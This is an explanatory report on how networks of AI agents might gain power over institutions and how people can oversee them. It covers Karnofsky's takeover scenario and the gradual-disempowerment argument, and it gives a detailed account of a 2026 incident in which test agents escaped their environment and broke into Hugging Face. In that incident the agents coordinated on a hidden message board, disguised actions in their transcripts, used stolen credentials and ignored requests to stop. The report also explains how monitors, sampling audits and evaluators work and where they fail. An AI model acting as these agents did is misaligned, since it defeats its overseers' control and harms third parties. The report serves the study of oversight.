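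Human organisations also need living people. Even a selfish ruler wants taxpayers, soldiers and doctors. Fisher points to the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a quarter of Cambodia's population and crippled their own ability to fight. Vietnam then invaded and defeated them. A state that could run its economy and army with machines would lose much less by mistreating its citizens.

Today's AI networks don't have this independence. People still build their chips, supply their electricity and pay for their servers, and the agents work mostly inside companies and governments that other institutions can sue, tax or vote out. For now, a misaligned network would most likely do harm as part of a human organisation, which would provide money and legal authority. The network would replace some of the employees who might have objected.

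## How could skilled work turn into power over people and institutions?

An accountant may understand a client's finances far better than the client, but she can't spend the money without the client's approval. Today's AI networks are in a similar position, because other people pay for their computers and grant their permissions. To become powerful in its own right, a network would have to turn its work into money, authority or access that people could not easily take back.

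### What the network would need from people

Agents already do work that customers pay for, but the payment goes to their owner. To keep any money, a network would need an account, and banks open accounts for people and companies, so it would need a human front, a company whose directors sign whatever it drafts, or somebody else's account. At the list prices of the compiler and Bun projects, a network of 10,000 agents would have to earn between $0.9 million and $2.3 million every day to cover its costs. With a stolen copy of the model, it could avoid the developer's mark-up, but it would still need the hardware. Anthropic's price-fixing experiment suggests that agents can be ruthless sellers, but it provides little evidence about whether they could make a living in a real market, where they would have to deal with banks, courts and tax inspectors.

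People may also hand over tasks and decisions because the agents do them well. The network then needs only their continued permission. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey of companies (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that half of the respondents who use AI at work thought it helped them make better decisions. Executives and junior staff gave similar answers. Companies use agents most in IT departments, knowledge management and software engineering, so AI's influence on top-level decisions probably comes mostly as advice. Executives are free to ignore that advice but may find it hard to do so, just as ministers in Weber's account found it hard to stand up to their expert officials.

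Being indispensable makes a network harder to switch off, though, as Weber saw, it isn't the same as being powerful. A hospital that has replaced its booking staff with AI agents can't suddenly switch them off without disrupting its clinics.

A network could also persuade people to do things for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), co-written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They were still more persuasive even when the experts chose the issue, researched it beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money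 to Save the Children.

Much of the AI's advantage seemed to come from producing more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A network would have no reason to accept those limits, and its copies could hold thousands of conversations at once. But giving to a children's charity costs the donor little, and most people approve of it. To gain power, a network might have to persuade a treasurer to move funds illegally or a guard to open a door, and either could lose their job or go to prison for it. The experiments don't show how much the AI's advantage would shrink when the listener risks that much.

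Computer access is the route with the clearest evidence from 2026. Normally a person has to grant it, but the agents in the July incident broke in without permission, though they had much more trouble staying in. The power that comes with access also has limits. Someone who controls a bank's computers can change the balances, but the bank and the courts can refuse to honour the changes once they notice. An intruder has more direct power where a computer controls a machine, such as a pump at a waterworks, because correcting a record doesn't reverse physical damage such as a flood.

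To use physical force, agents need robots, weapons or people who will take their orders. They could get weapons by breaking into the systems that control them, or an army could put agents in charge of its drones because agents react faster than soldiers. The second way is simpler because it needs no break-in. There is little public evidence on how agents could gain physical force, partly because armies keep much of what their systems can do secret. The July attack took place entirely on computers, and none of the agents' plans required moving anything physical.

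### The argument from numbers

Bostrom and others had imagined a takeover by an AI far cleverer than any person, one that could invent new weapons or manipulate people almost at will. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* drops that assumption and relies on numbers instead. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company builds an AI that can do any intellectual work that a person could do remotely.
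2. The company can soon run hundreds of millions of copies, and later perhaps billions.
3. Their owners put them to work throughout the economy, probably including management, and perhaps in charge of robots and military drones.
4. The copies have aims that conflict with people's, and they cooperate with each other.
5. They mostly behave well until they have a real chance of success, then secure property where nobody can switch them off.
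6. From there they build or take over enough military equipment to defeat everyone else.

Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the Internet. We would worry about those people even though they could not touch us, and he thinks we should worry about the AIs for the same reason.

In the fifth step, the AIs get to where humans couldn't shut them down. Karnofsky suggests that they would need at least one "headquarters" for this. A human ally might rent a building and servers in their own name, making it hard for the authorities to tell what the place was for. Or the AIs might falsify a company's records so that its managers believed the servers were earning money for them. From the headquarters, the AIs could buy more computers and recruit more people. It might eventually be dangerous enough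 that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. Karnofsky calls all this speculative and offers it only to illustrate what might happen.

Karnofsky also answers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so each could keep the others in check. He replies that this fails if the AIs side with each other against their owners, because the AIs people turned to for help would be on the other side too. Another objection is that people would notice the early signs and stop the AIs. He expects there would be signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, where people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them.

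The second step has the most support. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that an owner can copy an AI's memory as well as its program. If one agent spent a year learning how a ministry works, the owner could have a thousand agents with that experience within hours. According to the same paper, AI is unlikely to level off near human ability once we count collectives and organisations of AIs, although diminishing returns or a limit on computation could set a ceiling.

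Karnofsky's reply about the balance of power depends completely on the fourth step, which is an assumption. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, hundreds of agents, nearly all of them copies of one model, joined the same attack, but in a separate case, copies that Anthropic gave conflicting instructions sabotaged each other. Karnofsky's reply requires cooperation across rival owners and different models, which would go much further than anything seen in either case.

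Even with cooperation, numbers probably don't decide who wins. In 1901 fewer than 200,000 British people ruled almost 300 million Indians, with the help of Indian soldiers and clerks. The Indians were no less able than their rulers, but they did not control the army or the treasury. A figure like 300 million copies is therefore less impressive than it sounds. By the same reasoning, a fairly small network might be dangerous if it were well organised and had enough people working for it.

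### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual disempowerment* is the name for a different route to the same result, in which no AI rebels and nobody has to be deceived. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people largely because they need people. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
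2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly without trying, because the institutions depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads, since a rich industry can buy political influence and use it to get richer.
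6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or change the outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues call this a loss of alignment between society and its people. They mean something broader than a misaligned AI system, because the loss could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner asked.

In the economy, wages tie production to what people want. Companies make coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. If AI raises production to 1,000 while the workers' share falls to 10%, wages rise from 60 to 100. Workers are better off than before, but their wages buy only a tenth of what the economy makes, and most of its output may be computers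 and power stations for AI.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become hard to afford. People might get little warning. In a simplified model that the paper illustrates, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before AI can do every task.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed an educated workforce and a willing army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state that lived on taxes from AI companies. If its police and soldiers were also AI, citizens could no longer make the country ungovernable as a last resort.

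Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income is the obvious remedy, but it would make people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because it works only if the state continues to care what its citizens want.

This argument has counterexamples. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries do no paid work and receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. So people can keep their influence after an institution stops needing their labour, at least if they already have strong political rights. But neither case tests the whole argument, because Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, judge and serve in the army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would protect people for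 long, because elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law meant.

The argument is more persuasive about the direction of the pressure than about how far it will go. It doesn't establish how much human work an institution can lose before the tie breaks, and nobody has seen an institution lose nearly all of it.

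### The case for treating AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to be as important as electricity, which they also consider a normal technology. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species that may outgrow human control.

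Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they argue that an AI system should be compared with people who use AI. They don't think the system alone would have a meaningful advantage over those people in most work.

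Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, growing capability gives AI systems power. Then people lose control of that power. Researchers who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about stopping the first step, so they try to align powerful systems with what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the first step. They accept that capability may keep rising indefinitely, but see no reason people must give capable systems the means to do great harm.

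Adoption also slows the first step, because a new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for almost 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

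Mistakes slow the adoption of AI further where lives are at stake, because a few failures give hospitals good reason to be careful. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted were ones a doctor had already spotted.

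This caution also protects against misaligned systems. An AI has to do well at less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them from the shop, its owner will withdraw it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well only while people are testing it, but they regard this as an engineering problem and point out that AI can also help detect deception.

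A network can't remove most of these limits by becoming cleverer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes them as external to AI systems, so a system that improved its own design would still face them. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by the delay are well known. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists physical bottlenecks and shortages of computation or knowledge among the published objections to a very fast takeoff. A million agents might design a power station in a day, but they could not make its concrete set faster or skip the planning inquiry. They would also have to wait for any experiment on people to finish, however quickly they could analyse the results.

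### How well the objection holds up

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how AI might differ from them. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. If machines take over mental work too, it is hard to see where people would move next.

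Narayanan and Kapoor answer that more and more people will work on specifying what AI systems should do and on supervising them. But they concede that if a person has to approve every action, either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. Kulveit and colleagues similarly predict that companies with strict human oversight will lose to those without it. The two sides disagree about what happens between the extremes of approving every action and having no oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will want good control because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit.

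Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that this didn't happen with social media. Companies competed to make their feeds more absorbing, and regulators were slow to act because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. When a self-driving car hits somebody, it is clear whose car it was. Kulveit's scenario, a slow loss of human influence, would be much more like the social media case, so the normal-technology view is a weaker objection to it than to Karnofsky's scenario, which involves visible crimes. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they rank the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy among the most serious risks of normal AI, though they doubt that such risks threaten human survival.

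The July incident also raises a problem for their view. They expect both the benefits and the risks of AI to come mainly from its deployment, after systems have earned people's trust. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still taking a test, and nobody had yet given them a position of trust. But Hugging Face locked them out within days, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that ordinary security can limit the damage.

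Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2026 persuasion experiments don't refute the second prediction, because people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this point about an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. But the experiments do weaken their reasoning, which was that trained people already perform close to the best possible level and that speed rarely matters. AI beat highly trained people in the experiments, and its speed seems to have been a large part of the reason.

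They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified systems and needs separate treatment. This is reasonable for an essay, but it means their argument doesn't cover physical force, the last step in Karnofsky's argument. Two armies that each fear the other will automate first may not wait for a system to prove itself in less dangerous work.

Slow adoption might not always be safe, either. Karnofsky thinks a world with few AIs could be even more dangerous than one full of them, because a single misaligned system that escaped and copied itself would have little competition for servers.

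### Can institutions keep pace by using AI themselves?

If a ministry has the same models as the network it is trying to control, the network's skill gives it no obvious advantage. The ministry also has a budget, legal powers and often the cooperation of the company that made the model. Defenders can search their own software for flaws before an attacker does, and they can inspect the internals of a model they suspect. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that institutions already get ambitious work done without controlling what anyone thinks, by dividing authority, holding people to account and having others review the work. They could organise AI systems in the same way.

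This argument holds only if the institution's AI is really on its side and institutions adopt AI quickly enough. The first condition may fail if both networks run the same flawed model. The persuasion experiments show what can happen to people who don't adopt AI quickly enough, because the experts could match the AI only when the researchers slowed it down. An obvious next test would give the experts an AI assistant and let both sides work at full speed.

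The McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents, run in May and June 2026, suggests that some institutions are adopting AI agents much faster than others. Among companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% had moved beyond trials of AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%. Public bodies may be further behind. In the public and social sector, 17% of respondents said their organisation had built software with coding agents instead of buying it, compared with 32% overall, though only 71 people from that sector answered the question.

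Large companies are gaining an advantage over everyone else, including some of the organisations that would have to regulate them. This affects the balance of power even if no AI system is misaligned.

The effect on profits has been much smaller than the spread of agents would suggest. Only 37% of respondents said AI had made any difference to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the 39% that IT Brief Australia reported from the 2025 survey. That figure would miss even large growth in the effect at companies that already had one, but the share that credited AI with at least 5% of their profit and called its effect significant also stayed at about 6%.

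However, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them individually more productive. Some may be overestimating their gains. Their answers are also what we would expect if AI were following the path of the electric motor, which brought gains only after owners rebuilt their factories. Nearly three quarters of the most successful companies in the survey had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that organisations are increasingly limited by how much change they can absorb. A fifth of respondents also said that running costs had made their organisation restrict its use of AI.

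Companies have also been slow to replace people. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year. If they overestimate by the same proportion as last time, about 17% will see them.

These results support Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of change so far. They don't show which view of the long-term outcome is right, because Kulveit and colleagues give no date and their argument concerns institutions that have replaced most of their people. Headcount and profit are also only indirect measures of who is in charge, since a company could keep all its staff and still let agents make most of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. A rise in either would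 be a warning even if employment held steady.

### Where AI networks stand today

The table compares today's AI networks with a large human bureaucracy on the four measures of organisational power.

| Measure | Position of AI networks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled work | Ahead on volume and speed for digital tasks that are easy to check; behind on long, open-ended jobs | Agents can work in huge numbers, but they still fail at many tasks and people have to check the results |
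| Coordination | Behind on work with many connected parts; impossible to judge at the scale of a ministry | Controlled experiments have stopped at 80 agents, and the larger groups mostly did work that divides easily |
| Resources | Far behind | Networks use money and computers that belong to others, and the July agents soon lost what they took |
| Authority or force | Far behind on authority; impossible to judge on force | Agents hold no offices, and armies keep much of their work on AI secret |

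AI networks lead in skilled work but not yet on the other three measures, mainly because people decide what to hand over. But the four measures can change at very different speeds. Making agents reliable at long jobs takes years of research, while a minister can give a network control of a budget with one signature. Taking back that control is easy in the first week but much harder once the officials who used to do the work have retired and nobody else remembers how.

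## Can people oversee and stop a system of this size?

A network's owner has to notice that something is wrong before they can take back control. In July 2026, OpenAI owned both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the computers those agents were supposed to stay on. But OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

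### Two months of warnings

The agents wrote to each other through an internal server that was only supposed to give them software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff saw signs of this almost two months before they understood it.

| When | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage still did not know about the board |
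| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents and their board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | The server went down, and staff found accounts and software on it that nobody had authorised | They rebuilt it on July 6, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face had found intruders in its systems | It cut off their access |
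| July 17 | OpenAI had learned of the intrusion at Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to its own agents | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The alarm worked in June, but staff let the agents carry on even though they had found the right test and the message board. A week later, the people handling the outage treated it as an ordinary security breach and closed the holes they had found. Agents were using a new board on July 8.

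Part of the trouble was that nobody was clearly responsible for the problem. OpenAI now says that such behaviour may not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, so several specialist teams have to look at it together. It is writing rules on which signs staff must report, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Weber thought every office needed fixed duties like these, but OpenAI had not spelled them out for agents that organise themselves.

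Switching everything off took another nine days. In the first hours of July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By July 23 OpenAI thought it had shut down every version of the research model behind the attack, but it found one more on July 29.

The agents had also stored keys on the server for others to use. On July 19, agents running a different model found the keys and used them to regain administrator control. So stopping the agents in a network may not be enough if later agents can use what they left behind.

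Most of the agents on the board had stopped long before OpenAI acted. Their runs ended together on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Until somebody finds the cause, this can't count as a success for oversight. Hugging Face, the victim, took the first step that clearly stopped what agents were doing when it cut off access on July 13.

### Reading the records

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 or so transcripts, about what it cost to run an agent for one to three days in the compiler and Bun projects. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, a person reading 240 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 100 working years to read them all.

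AI agents can read far faster than people. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read the whole collection in about ten minutes. Judging what the text meant was the difficult part. The investigators call their AI analysts "often unreliable", and the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which three people had to check.

Some of the errors were simple. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Small changes in a question also changed the answer a lot. One search found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches found about 50%.

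An analyst made a worse error when reading about an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a change to private code at Hugging Face and had given the change a misleadingly harmless description. The analyst did not make clear that this was malicious. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. The attackers had made the same mistake when they treated a colleague's permission as if it came from someone entitled to give it.

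Both analysts ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using a different model might have helped, and comparing its answers with GPT-5.6 Sol's would at least have shown which findings needed a person's attention.

The records were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had disguised some of their actions. The cases the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, but their search missed others, including one by the agent that founded the board.

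The investigators could check the messages against the transcripts because the two came from separate sources. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had sent each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. An agent that wanted to hide an action would have had to change both records. But OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained control of the server hosting it, so the investigators could not rule out that someone had edited the board.

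They also needed more than one visit. OpenAI first planned for two days and supplied about 285 transcripts, then invited them back twice and provided many more. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a project stage was the name of a leading agent. If they had stopped after the first two days, they could have misunderstood the group's basic organisation.

Still, the investigators thought the job would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI. They believed people with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but the work would have taken 100 working years.

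### Watching agents while they run

An owner has to watch agents as they work to stop an incident in progress, because an investigation only helps with later ones. OpenAI does this with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model reads the reasoning that agents write before they act. Before July, this monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

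That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors using hindsight from this incident, and the monitors may do worse on a new kind of misbehaviour. An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself, as June 27 showed. OpenAI therefore now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something, so agents might have an hour before anyone stopped them. The July board carried about 400 messages an hour in its first three hours.

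False alarms limit how many agents a monitoring system can cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor checks each of 30,000 agents once an hour and wrongly raises a severe alarm in one check out of 100,000. It would produce about seven false alarms a day, which a small team could handle. With a million agents, it would produce 240 a day. If each took half an hour to clear, staff would spend 120 hours a day on them, and the owner would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown, which would solve the staffing problem but make each false alarm more disruptive.

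Monitoring of this kind also depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend. In July they tried to disguise their actions but made little effort to hide their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning. If a developer rewarded agents for reasoning that merely looked harmless, it could lose its best source of warnings.

Hugging Face had better results using AI on a narrower problem. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorted security alerts helped the company notice the attack. AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days to work out the timeline and which credentials the intruders had touched. Staff can check findings like these against other records, but an explanation of why an agent joined an attack is much harder to check.

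The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters, which are meant to stop attackers, blocked the work because it contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. The attackers in this case were running with such filters turned off.

### What auditors and courts can do

No one reads everything a human bureaucracy writes either. Auditors check a sample, and this might have worked surprisingly well in July. OpenAI has said only that it was running tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, about 4% of them were on the board, and a random sample of 75 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of those. At $300 per agent, AI analysts could have reviewed all 75 for around $23,000.

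Sampling is much less effective at catching small groups. To have the same chance of catching one of ten conspirators among 30,000 agents, an auditor would need about 7,800 transcripts, which would cost about $2.3 million. Ten agents can do less damage than 1,200, but they could recruit others before the next audit.

Auditors of AI have some advantages over auditors of people, since an AI system can leave a written account of its reasoning before each decision and officials don't. But a court can question an official under oath and punish a lie. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. Punishing an agent would probably achieve little, so the penalties that make human institutions take audits seriously would have to fall on the agent's owner.

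Human checks also get much of their strength from independence. Britain's National Audit Office reports to Parliament and has a legal right to see the documents of the departments it audits. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, though the two sides agreed on the questions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the report. They stand by their findings, but admit considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and say this affected some decisions about the text. Tax inspectors don't face this pressure because they don't need an invitation.

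Courts and parliaments are slow, which matters less when the officials they oversee are slow too. A judge who rules against an unlawful tax demand a year later can still order the money returned. The attack in July, however, went from a stolen credential to control of Hugging Face's servers in about two days. Courts and parliaments can assign blame and change the rules afterwards, but someone closer to the agents needs the power to stop them in time.

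### Rules for populations of agents

Some researchers want to build the checks into the network. Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider the possibility that general ability will first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills rather than in any single agent. They propose keeping such groups inside controlled virtual markets. Rules would govern transactions between agents, and audits, reputations and human oversight would help handle agents that misbehave.

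This would fill a gap in the July board, where an agent could ignore a request to stop without consequence. An agent with a bad reputation could lose access to shared tools. But a market doesn't make its members serve the public. The sellers in Anthropic's experiment began to fix prices as soon as they could talk, so a market of agents would need someone to enforce competition law. The rules also apply only to agents that stay inside the market, and the July agents had already escaped from where their owner had put them.

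Reputations require stable identities. If every agent had carried an identifier naming its owner, Hugging Face might have been able to call OpenAI on July 13. When Hugging Face published its account three days later, it still did not know which model the attackers were running. An agent willing to use stolen credentials may not show its own identifier, though, so identifiers help most with agents that follow the rules.

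Records helped more. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them, and its logs contained the name of OpenAI's server. The companies made the connection by sharing what they had found. A rule requiring owners to keep records where agents can't change them, and to compare those records quickly after an attack, would have helped even though the agents had no official identities.

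### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Outside groups used to test models mostly after they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that much of the risk depends on how a company works, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An outsider can't learn this by testing the model alone.

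In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. A White House agreement later that month also committed large AI companies to outside evaluation, but it is voluntary. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's.

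Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block their findings. It can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of three access levels, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

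Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a leading AI company. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, which would be 5,000 for each evaluator. The evaluators would have to rely on AI for most of the reading and would face the same problems that caused in July.

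OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

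There is already some evidence that outsiders find problems companies miss. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

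Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or money, or if companies ignore their findings. It suggests that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to publicly confirm or refute. For example, an outsider could have shown before July that the claim "Our monitors cover every test" was false.

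If audits were mandatory, the company could not refuse them. The rules could also set who pays the auditors, to limit conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and shredded documents as Enron collapsed in 2001. METR takes no payment from OpenAI for its assessments, but donations and free credits may not be enough to fund inspections of a whole industry.

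At the end of November, embedded evaluation at both companies still depended on promises and private contracts. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish as much as it did about the July incident. A less open company could have told the public far less. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

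A stricter law could apply only to companies that run very large numbers of capable agents, since only they could produce an incident like July's. This is one answer to the usual objection that the leading companies would use stricter rules to shut out competitors. An inspection that costs several million dollars is a small expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up.

### Pausing

OpenAI paused part of its training twice in 2026. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it improved its security, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

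During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

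The pause was useful because OpenAI found these routes before agents in a real run could use them. But the barriers had already been repaired once after July, so there may be more flaws to find. OpenAI says its tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Agents might still be able to do this with more effort, and the July agents worked for days.

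OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies had asked the US government to begin planning for a coordinated slowdown, which could give companies more time without letting a rival get ahead. Some investors say such plans are an attempt by the leading companies to protect their position, and Trump has shown little interest in slowing the industry. A company that pauses alone risks falling further behind its competitors with each extra week of testing, so it may restart before anyone outside has checked the repairs.
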